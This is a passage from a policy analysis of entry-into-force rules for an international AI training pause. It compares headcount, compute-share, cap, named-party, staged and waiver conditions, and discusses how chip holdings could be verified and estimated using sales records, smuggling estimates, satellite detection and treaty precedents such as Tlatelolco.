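The best evidence for the world total comes from the companies that design and sell chips, although most of them don't publish the number sold. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that Epoch AI estimates this number for Nvidia and AMD by dividing their AI chip revenue by an estimated average price. Epoch AI puts the price of AMD's MI300X at $10,000 to $15,000, so a billion dollars of sales could mean 67,000 to 100,000 chips.

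The estimate for Amazon starts from two data-centre campuses with about 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips. These are judged to be roughly half of all Trainium2 chips, which puts the total between 2 and 3 million. That range spans about 670,000 H100-equivalents, as much computing power as Epoch AI thinks smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025. Amazon could remove the uncertainty about its own chips, but not about smuggled ones, by joining the pause and declaring its stock.

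Simple mistakes can also distort the compute share. Epoch AI (2026) reported in April that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category called "Other", which inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or about 5 per cent. If the true total was 20 million and members held 18 million, their share would have been 90 per cent, but the mistaken total of 21 million would have put it at 85.7 per cent, which could have delayed the pause.

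The ownership figures are also incomplete. According to Epoch AI, they cover chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, so they leave out every Chinese designer except Huawei. Totals also differ by source. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI data that give a total of 20.2 million, 18 per cent more than Stanford HAI's 17.1 million, perhaps because the two figures have different dates.

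Despite their faults, sales and production records include a chip wherever it ends up, which is a large advantage over adding up each party's known holdings. In the example above, they would include the 10 uncounted units as long as a known factory had made them.

Members could therefore apply a share rule cautiously by taking the world total from production records, subtracting the chips that inspectors had seen in members' hands, and treating the rest as outside compute. Lost and broken chips would then count as outside compute, which errs on the safe side by understating the members' share. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement similarly counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

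The method would be demanding. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a named company. It assigned 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. If every named company joined, they could therefore prove a share of only 78 per cent. Some of the smaller owners would presumably come forward if the pause depended on them, but an owner that wanted to stay out could remain unknown.

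### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world total.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and press reports describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. The total is about 375,000 if they cover 80 per cent of all smuggling, and about 3 million if they cover 10 per cent. Epoch AI also allows for false allegations and for chips that never arrived in China, which is partly why its upper figure is lower than 3 million.

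It checked the result by estimating how many chips Chinese dealers sell, which gives 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the evidence of diverted chips. The agreement is encouraging, though some cases appear in both sets of evidence and the number of dealers is a guess. CNAS (2025), a security think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The sellers' stated stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the underlying data patchy and probably unreliable.

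Customs records can reveal smuggling without showing where the chips went. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. An inventory has the same limitation. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 may be in China or in a warehouse.

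The world total includes smuggled Nvidia chips because Nvidia sold them, but an agreement could credit them to the wrong party. Suppose sales records show that companies in member states bought 90 of the world's 100 units, but smugglers then moved 3 of them to a state outside the pause. Members would actually have 87 per cent of the total, and outsiders would have 13 units instead of 10. Counting only chips that inspectors have seen avoids this error.

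### Chinese production

Chips from factories that nobody monitors can be missing from the total. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output that You and colleagues found range from 200,000 chips, by the US Commerce Department, to about 805,000, by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The investment firm Bernstein estimated 700,000. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, leaving out those Huawei made with processor parts from TSMC in Taiwan.

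The highest and lowest estimates of computing power differ by about 2 per cent of the world total. That gap is too small to matter much under a 75 per cent threshold, but under a 99 per cent threshold it would be larger than the at most 1 per cent of compute that non-participants could have.

The table compares the published ranges. The ChinaTalk figure is a projection by an analyst at that newsletter. The least certain numbers in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* are for older chips such as Nvidia's A100, because companies sold the same model worldwide and few records separate out the Chinese share.

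| Estimate | Central figure (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Smuggled into China in 2024 (CNAS) | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2025 (You and colleagues) | 530,000 | 450,000–620,000 |

Huawei's chip output may become harder to estimate. Epoch AI thinks that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits this output, and that Huawei has been adding stockpiled and smuggled memory to its domestic supply. An outsider estimating how many chips Huawei can make would therefore also have to estimate how much memory it has in storage.

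### Looking for data centres

Sales records can show that a chip exists and often who bought it, but members also need to know where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites with only about 15 per cent of the world's chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites, so a government could certainly find more.

Satellites work well for detecting big sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A building for that many chips needs only about 2,000 square metres, but it also needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on small buildings. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

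Smaller sites look ordinary. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt limit relies heavily on one program for classifying satellite images, which found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but four data centres are too small a sample to show much about what the agencies would miss.

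Electricity records have similar limits. A large cluster draws power steadily day and night, which distinguishes it from most offices and shops but not from smelters, paper mills or cryptocurrency mines. A site's power use also doesn't give an exact chip count. OpenAI has disclosed that it had about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's compute still extends about 25 per cent on either side of the central estimate.

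A state could hide a cluster more successfully than these figures suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that members could not rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think about a million chips may have no traceable owner, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster. That many would be about 5 per cent of the world total, and roughly 1.6 times what SpaceXAI was using in December 2025.

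### Training across many sites

Developers can also train one model on chips in several places. This makes a count by site much less reliable, because a state could divide a large cluster into pieces too small to notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of separate clusters of 5,000 chips and argues that a state could probably hide each one, if it could get the chips.

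Twenty of these clusters would hold 100,000 chips. A satellite survey might miss all twenty, but production records would still include every chip. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres. Clusters are also getting easier to hide, because chips' computing power per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a cluster that needs 5 megawatts today would need about 2 megawatts if it were built with chips made two years from now.

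According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), whistleblowers and chain-of-custody records, which show who has held a chip since it left the factory, could still be effective even if developers trained on many small clusters. But if thousands of consumer devices could train a dangerous model, checks on AI chips would no longer be enough. A compute share would then mean little too, because both its numerator and its denominator would leave out much of the relevant compute.

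### Registries and location checks

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry of who holds each chip and where, along with chain-of-custody records and checks on a chip's location after its sale. The paper acknowledges that not all of its mechanisms are ready to use.

Location checks are among the less mature methods. Scher and colleagues note that current AI chips lack the necessary firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Owners could decline to install it, and a government could probably defeat it. More secure versions might take two to five years to develop, according to an estimate they cite. A registry can still help find outsiders' chips by elimination. Members can cross each registered serial number off the production list, and the remaining numbers belong to outsiders or to members who are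 cheating.

### The MIRI draft's inspections

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would require members to put every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if their connection is fast enough or they work together on the same job. This definition is meant to stop members from splitting up their clusters, and the draft would also restrict research on distributed training, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

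Members would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to submit a register listing the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of these chips. They would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors would have continuing access to the declared facilities, and a facility would have to shut down if they could not verify what its chips were doing.

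Scher and colleagues would begin with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and the quickest to train on. The table combines their timetable with the outward signs described by them and by Koopmanschap and Barten. The training times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed, so they are shorter than those calculated earlier.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Outward signs | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Under monitoring by |
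|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Substations and large cooling plant | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Chillers like a hospital's | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | Almost none | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | None | 2 years | Year 2 |

Finding every cluster down to 1,000 chips by day 10 looks optimistic in a country the size of China or the United States, especially as Scher and colleagues are unsure how easy clusters of that size are to find. But most chips are in a few large facilities, so members could account for most of their compute quickly.

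If a member suspects another of hiding chips, it can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to an undeclared site. The host state must give access within 24 hours, and other members can watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. No member would have to accept more than 20 of these a year.

The approval process is the weak point because the United States and China can each veto challenge inspections on the Executive Council, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. This would give a nervous rival little reassurance, even though both countries would also run their own intelligence operations under the MIRI draft and a refusal would itself look suspicious. The version from *If Anyone Builds It* requires approval from only a majority of its larger council.

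### Would members count the chips anyway?

A pause triggered by a headcount still needs nearly all of these checks. If C, D and E start one under the "three of five" rule, each will want to know that the other two have stopped training, so they need to find one another's chips and see what those chips are running. They can then add up their combined compute, the numerator of a compute share, with almost no extra work. They would also want a rough idea of how much compute A and B had, to judge how far they were falling behind.

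A share rule needs evidence of members' compute before the agreement takes effect, because that is when members have to decide whether they have met the threshold. Under the MIRI draft, this evidence would arrive only after the pause had started, since nobody has a right to inspect anything until the agreement is in force and the first full register is due up to 120 days after that.

Governments could get around this by letting the duties to declare chips and admit inspectors take effect first. Treaty law allows states to apply part of an agreement provisionally, and the pause itself could wait until inspectors had confirmed the share. Scher and colleagues similarly want governments to track their own clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, and perhaps disclose the major ones, before the agreement starts. But a state would then show its rivals where its data centres are without knowing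 whether the pause would ever happen. A cautious government might accept this for its commercial data centres but not for its military ones.

Early inspections would not establish the world total needed to calculate a compute share, because outsiders would not have to admit inspectors. Measuring a share also requires counting chips that compliance checks can ignore. Members checking compliance look for clusters large enough to break the rules, so they can ignore a million chips spread across small offices in groups of eight, but a world total that left out those chips would be about 5 per cent too low. Drafters could avoid this error by counting only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in both the numerator and the denominator, but they would then need to know how outsiders had arranged their chips as well as how many they had.

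A share rule therefore adds little work in verifying members' chips but a good deal in estimating everyone else's. It is most practical when the threshold is moderate and the members' share is well above it. If the threshold is 75 per cent and members have a recorded share of 85 per cent, uncounted chips would have to exceed 13 per cent of the recorded total to bring members below the threshold. That is well above the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling, even if all the smuggled chips were missing from the record.

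Keeping the share up to date is harder. If the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, it rises by about a quarter in the 90 days between updates of the MIRI register. Members would know their own new holdings but would have to estimate again how much of the growth had gone to outsiders. Under a headcount, they would only need to check whether anyone had left.

### A table fixed at signing

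The parties could avoid most of these arguments by agreeing on a table of shares when they sign, much as the Paris negotiators did with emissions. If the table gave A 70 per cent, B 15 and C 6, their signatures would count for 91 per cent even if someone later discovered smuggling. Nobody would need to inspect an outsider or wait for a new estimate, so the share rule would be almost as easy to verify as a headcount.

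The figures would soon be wrong. Suppose the world's compute grows from 100 units to 250 in the year after signing, and D and E's combined holdings grow from 9 units to 45. A, B and C then have 205 of the 250 units, or 82 per cent, but the table still shows 91 per cent. Under a 90 per cent threshold, they could start the pause without realising that outsiders had twice the share they had planned for.

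A fixed list worked well for battleships because there were few of them, they were easy to see, and a new one took years to build. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the warships its members had to scrap, and members gave one another inventories of their largest ships and their tonnage. A fixed list suits chips less well because they are small and numerous, and more than half of the world's computing power is less than a year old.

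The parties would also have to agree on the shares in the table. Under the 75 per cent rule, E would want its share listed as 5 per cent instead of 4, because A and E could then start the pause together and E would gain some bargaining power. A party that wanted the pause to start without its participation would argue for a lower figure. The shares must add up to 100, so raising one party's share lowers the share of others, and a state that stayed away from the negotiations could not correct its own figure.

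These arguments would at least happen before anyone was bound. A dispute over the total on the day the pause was due to start would be worse, because a reluctant party could use it as an excuse to keep training. A fixed table is therefore probably better than a fresh estimate for deciding when a pause starts, if the parties set the threshold a few points higher to allow for errors and expect to reach it within months. Members would still need the regular recounts described earlier to decide whether to continue the pause. The table should have an expiry date. If it lapsed after six months, the parties would have to agree on new figures before the old ones became badly misleading, although the world's stock of chips would have grown by more than half by then.

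## Would combining the counts, or naming the required parties, work better?

Drafters can avoid some faults of a plain headcount or compute share by combining the two or choosing a different condition. Each alternative has its own weaknesses, which are clearest when it is applied to the five parties.

### A number and a share together

If a pause needs three of the five parties and 75 per cent of compute, A must join, because the other four hold only 30 per cent between them. Any two others can complete the group, since even A, D and E have 79 per cent. A is pivotal whenever it joins third, fourth or fifth, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 3/5, and the others have 1/10 each. E, which had no power under the 75 per cent rule alone, now has as much as B.

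Requiring a minimum number of signatories also makes the pause more stable. With the earlier payoffs, the plain 75 per cent rule failed because C could drop out and let A and B pause without it, after which A left too. If the agreement needs a third signature, C has a reason to stay. A and B could also pause with D or E as the third member, though A would gain only 1.2 with E. A would still lose from any pause without B, so a pause is hard to form without B even though B has no formal veto.

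A double threshold is also less sensitive to errors in the compute figures. The same groups can start the pause at any required share above 30 per cent and up to 79 per cent. If drafters wrote "three of five and 55 per cent", estimates could be wrong by more than 20 percentage points without changing which groups qualify. This margin exists only because A is so much larger than the rest, but the United States has a similar lead among states.

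The headcount has to exclude parties with nothing to pause. If F, a state without AI compute, can be the third signatory, then A, B and F meet the threshold with 85 per cent. C is again not needed and leaves, and A refuses to join. The drafters could avoid this by counting only parties with at least 2 per cent of compute, or only those that host a frontier developer.

### A list of required parties

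A named-party rule can require a developer with few chips to join. Suppose E is the open-weight developer from the earlier example, three months behind A, and the agreement lists A, B and E. Those three each have an index of 1/3, and C and D each have 0. With the earlier payoffs, this pause would hold, and A would again gain 1.2.

Naming the required parties suits a field with few frontier developers, but it gives each of them a veto. If each party independently has a one-in-ten chance of refusing whatever the terms, the chance that none refuses is 73 per cent for a list of three and 43 per cent for a list of eight, such as the five leading American laboratories plus DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The list would also go out of date quickly. A list from 2022 would have included neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot, which were founded in 2023.

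The obvious remedy is to update the list, but someone has to decide on the changes. Officials have been given similar decisions before. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the EU AI Act leaves revisions of its compute threshold to the EU's AI Office, and President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, left them to the Commerce Secretary. But changing a compute threshold affects every developer above or below it, whereas adding a name gives one company or state a veto, so governments would probably be less willing to leave that to officials.

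A procedure in the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, could be adapted to update the list of required parties. It lets the head of the technical body change the compute limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. This would be quick enough to add a developer that had just reached the frontier. But the United States and China could each use their veto on the council to keep a rival off the list permanently. Other parties can only recommend amendments, which the council may ignore.

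A published test would leave less room for favouritism. The list could include every developer whose best public model is within six months of the frontier. On the December 2026 figures, Moonshot would qualify at 93 days behind, and Amazon would qualify by less than a week at 177 days behind. A developer could avoid being listed by keeping its best model private, so the test would need some way to include unreleased models.

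Removing a name is riskier than adding one. If B refuses to join and the others remove it from the list, A may have to pause without B, the rival whose participation was A's reason for signing. Existing signatories should be free to withdraw after such a change. Once a pause has begun, a newly listed developer should not be able to end it by refusing to join.

### A cap on outside compute

An agreement could start once non-members hold no more than a fixed amount of compute, rather than once members hold a given share. With an illustrative world total of ten million H100-equivalents, a cap of one million would at first have the same effect as a 90 per cent share rule. Both would require A and B to join, along with C or D.

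The two rules give different results as the world's stock of chips grows. Suppose all five parties' holdings grow 2.5-fold a year. After six weeks D and E together exceed one million, so A, B and C can no longer start the pause unless D or E joins. After a year E alone reaches one million, and from then on every party has a veto. A 90 per cent share rule would not have changed who has a veto, but the amount of compute it allowed outside the pause would have risen to 2.5 million.

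The cap gives the parties a good reason to sign early. It also means that a negotiation that lasts a year will require unanimity.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a precedent for absolute limits. It allowed Iran 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and about 5,000 working centrifuges for enrichment, so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb. Drafters of a pause could also work backwards from a minimum time to a limit on chips. If the training limit were 10^27 operations and they wanted any outsider to need a year to reach it, no outsider could hold more than about 80,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed.

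Unlike outsiders to a pause, however, Iran had agreed to inspections. Also, about a million chips may have no traceable owner, so members could not prove that they had met a cap of 80,000. A cap of one million is more realistic, but it would still be hard to confirm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it would be feasible, though not trivial, for a state to secretly set up hundreds of megawatts of power for a training run spread over many sites. At roughly one megawatt per thousand H100s, 300 megawatts would run 300,000 chips.

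Better algorithms would also weaken the cap, sometimes suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed for a given capability 7.2-fold. Another advance of that size would make a million outside chips as useful for training as 7.2 million were before.

### Obligations that tighten in stages

An agreement could impose stricter obligations as participation grows. It could require members to report their chips once any three parties had joined, to halve their frontier development once members together held 75 per cent of compute, and to stop it at 90 per cent.

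Halving the obligation is not enough to persuade A, which would lose 35 and gain 28 from a half-pause on its own. The stages do change C's decision, though, because each new stage makes some party pivotal again. Without C, A and B reach only the half-pause, which is worth 34 to C. If C joins, it brings about the full pause and gets 66.8.

The first stage can also supply the evidence that later stages need. If three parties have already been reporting and admitting inspectors, much of that evidence exists by the time they approach 75 per cent.

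The slower route that Scher and colleagues sketch has a similar order, but its stages depend on growing trust between governments rather than a participation threshold. Other countries could report their data centres in the same format as the United States and China, and those two governments would test ways to check what chips were being used for before any ban on large training runs took effect.

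Staging has drawbacks. Scher and colleagues warn that bringing chips under monitoring in steps gives states more opportunities to hide some of them. A party that expected the 90 per cent stage to begin in six months could also spend those months on its largest training run. Finke describes the same problem at the end of an agreement, when developers who expect it to expire use the remaining time to prepare.

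The agreement could also stall at the reporting stage. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, as Scher and colleagues note. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground and continued for nearly three decades. If a pause stalled at reporting, members would at least know how far the others had got, but the agreement would not slow anyone down.

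### The Tlatelolco waiver

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in February 1967, bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. Its conditions for entry into force were about as strict as they could be. According to CIL's *Tlatelolco Treaty*, a record kept by the Centre for International Law, Article 28 set four:

- every eligible state in the region had to ratify;
- so did every outside state with territories there, through a separate protocol;
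- every nuclear power had to ratify a second protocol, promising to respect the zone;
- the members had to conclude inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

But any signatory could waive these conditions for itself, "wholly or in part", when it ratified or later. The treaty then took effect for that state immediately, or once any conditions it hadn't waived were met. When the treaty was in force for eleven states, Mexico, the depositary, had to call a meeting to set up the treaty's agency, OPANAL.

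Mexico ratified and waived the conditions in September 1967, and El Salvador did the same on 22 April 1968. CIL gives that second date for the treaty's entry into force, presumably because two states are enough for a treaty to have effect between them. NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty* gives 25 April 1969, when Barbados became the eleventh state to ratify and waive the conditions. The treaty was in force for 23 states by the start of 1989, according to Atomic Archive's *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)*.

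The states with the most to give up were among the last to join. OPANAL's *Memorandum from the General Secretariat* (1995) describes Argentina and Brazil as the region's most advanced nuclear states in 1967. Brazil ratified the treaty in January 1968 but kept the conditions, so it was not bound until it waived them in May 1994. Chile waited almost 20 years between ratifying and waiving the conditions, according to the Dutch government database Verdragenbank (*Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*). Argentina did not ratify until 1994. OPANAL credits amendments to the treaty, including changes to its inspection rules, with bringing all three in. Cuba was the last state in the region to join, in October 2002.

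The treaty would have bound nobody for 35 years without the waiver. Instead, it covered most of the region within a decade or so, and the reluctant states had a working agency to join.

For an AI pause, the waiver could backfire. Suppose the threshold is 90 per cent, and C, D and E waive it and pause early. If A and B then join, all five pause and A gains 10. If A refuses, it gains 12 from C, D and E's pause and gives up nothing, so the early pause has removed its reason to join. Mexico's early commitment created less of a problem because Brazil's nuclear programme was not in a race with Mexico's.

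Waivers that expire after a year would help, since A could not count on the free benefit lasting. A partial waiver may be even more useful. B could declare that it will pause as soon as A does, whatever C, D and E decide. B would then be bound at 85 per cent, while the general threshold stayed at 90. A would still need one more party to make the pause worthwhile, but it would no longer have to wonder whether B would join.

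### Seven rules on the same five cases

The table applies each rule to five situations. It assumes that members recount compute every six months and that the pause lapses if its condition no longer holds. A "unit" is 1 per cent of the original world total, or 100,000 H100-equivalents.

1. F to J, five states without AI compute, are the only ones to sign.
2. A signs alone, with 70 per cent of compute.
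3. Everyone signs except E, the open-weight developer three months behind A.
4. All five parties have paused and frozen their holdings, and a newcomer outside the pause builds up 40 units.
5. Everyone except D has paused, and D turns out to have 10 units that nobody had counted, on top of its 5.

| Rule | 1. F to J sign | 2. A signs alone | 3. All but E sign | 4. Newcomer grows | 5. Hidden chips found |
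|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount: any three parties | Pause starts but stops no chips | No pause | Starts without E | Continues | Continues |
| Share: 75% | No pause | No pause | Starts without E | Lapses | Continues |
| Double: three parties and 75% | No pause | No pause | Starts without E | Lapses | Continues |
| Named parties: A, B and E | No pause | No pause | No pause | Continues | Continues |
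| Cap: one million outside | No pause | No pause | Starts without E | Lapses | Lapses |
| Stages: three parties, 75%, 90% | Reporting only | Nothing starts | Full pause without E | Falls back to reporting | Falls back to half-pause |
| Waiver: 75%, unless waived | Binds those that waive but stops no chips | Binds A only if it waives | Starts without E | Lapses, except for those that waived | Continues |

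The share and double rows are identical only because A is five points short of 75 per cent. If A bought another 20 units while nobody else grew, it would hold 90 of 120 and could start the pause alone under the share rule, but it would still need two others under the double threshold.

In the third case, only the named-party rule prevents a pause that leaves E free, and it does so by blocking the pause altogether. That is a lot to give up when parties with 96 per cent of compute are ready to stop. But E could match the paused models in about three months and publish the weights for anyone to build on. If the members think that would defeat the purpose, they should name E. If they think a few months' delay is still worth having, they should start without E and plan for what happens when it catches up.

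The newcomer's 40 units bring the members' share down to 71 per cent (100 ÷ 140). The cap fails much earlier, when the newcomer passes 10 units, and the staged agreement drops from a full pause to a half-pause at just over 11. "Continues" may not be the better result, because under a headcount or a fixed list, members stay bound while an outsider builds more than twice B's compute. They might still be able to withdraw legally, since treaty law allows this after some fundamental and unforeseen changes of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members is a likely example. But a newcomer's growth is easy to foresee, so members would be safer with an explicit clause.

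Under the Treaty of Tlatelolco, if a new nuclear power arises after the treaty is in force throughout the region, states that did not waive the condition that nuclear powers sign the protocol can ask to suspend the treaty for themselves until the new power signs. A pause could similarly let each member choose, when it joins, whether the emergence of a new frontier developer would release it from its commitments.

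D's hidden chips raise outside compute from 5 units to 15 and lower the members' share from 95 per cent to about 86. The share is still above 75 per cent, so the share rule and the double threshold are still met, but outside compute now exceeds the cap, and the full pause ends under the staged rule. The cap arguably gives the most accurate result, since D has three times the compute that members thought it had. But it also allows one intelligence report to end the pause, which gives a member that wants to leave a reason to produce one. The staged agreement is less sensitive to a disputed estimate, which would end half of the pause instead of all of it.

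If the hidden chips had belonged to A, the pause would have passed every test in the table, and members would have had to treat the chips as a breach of the agreement instead. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip were tracked from the factory into a monitored site, members would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.
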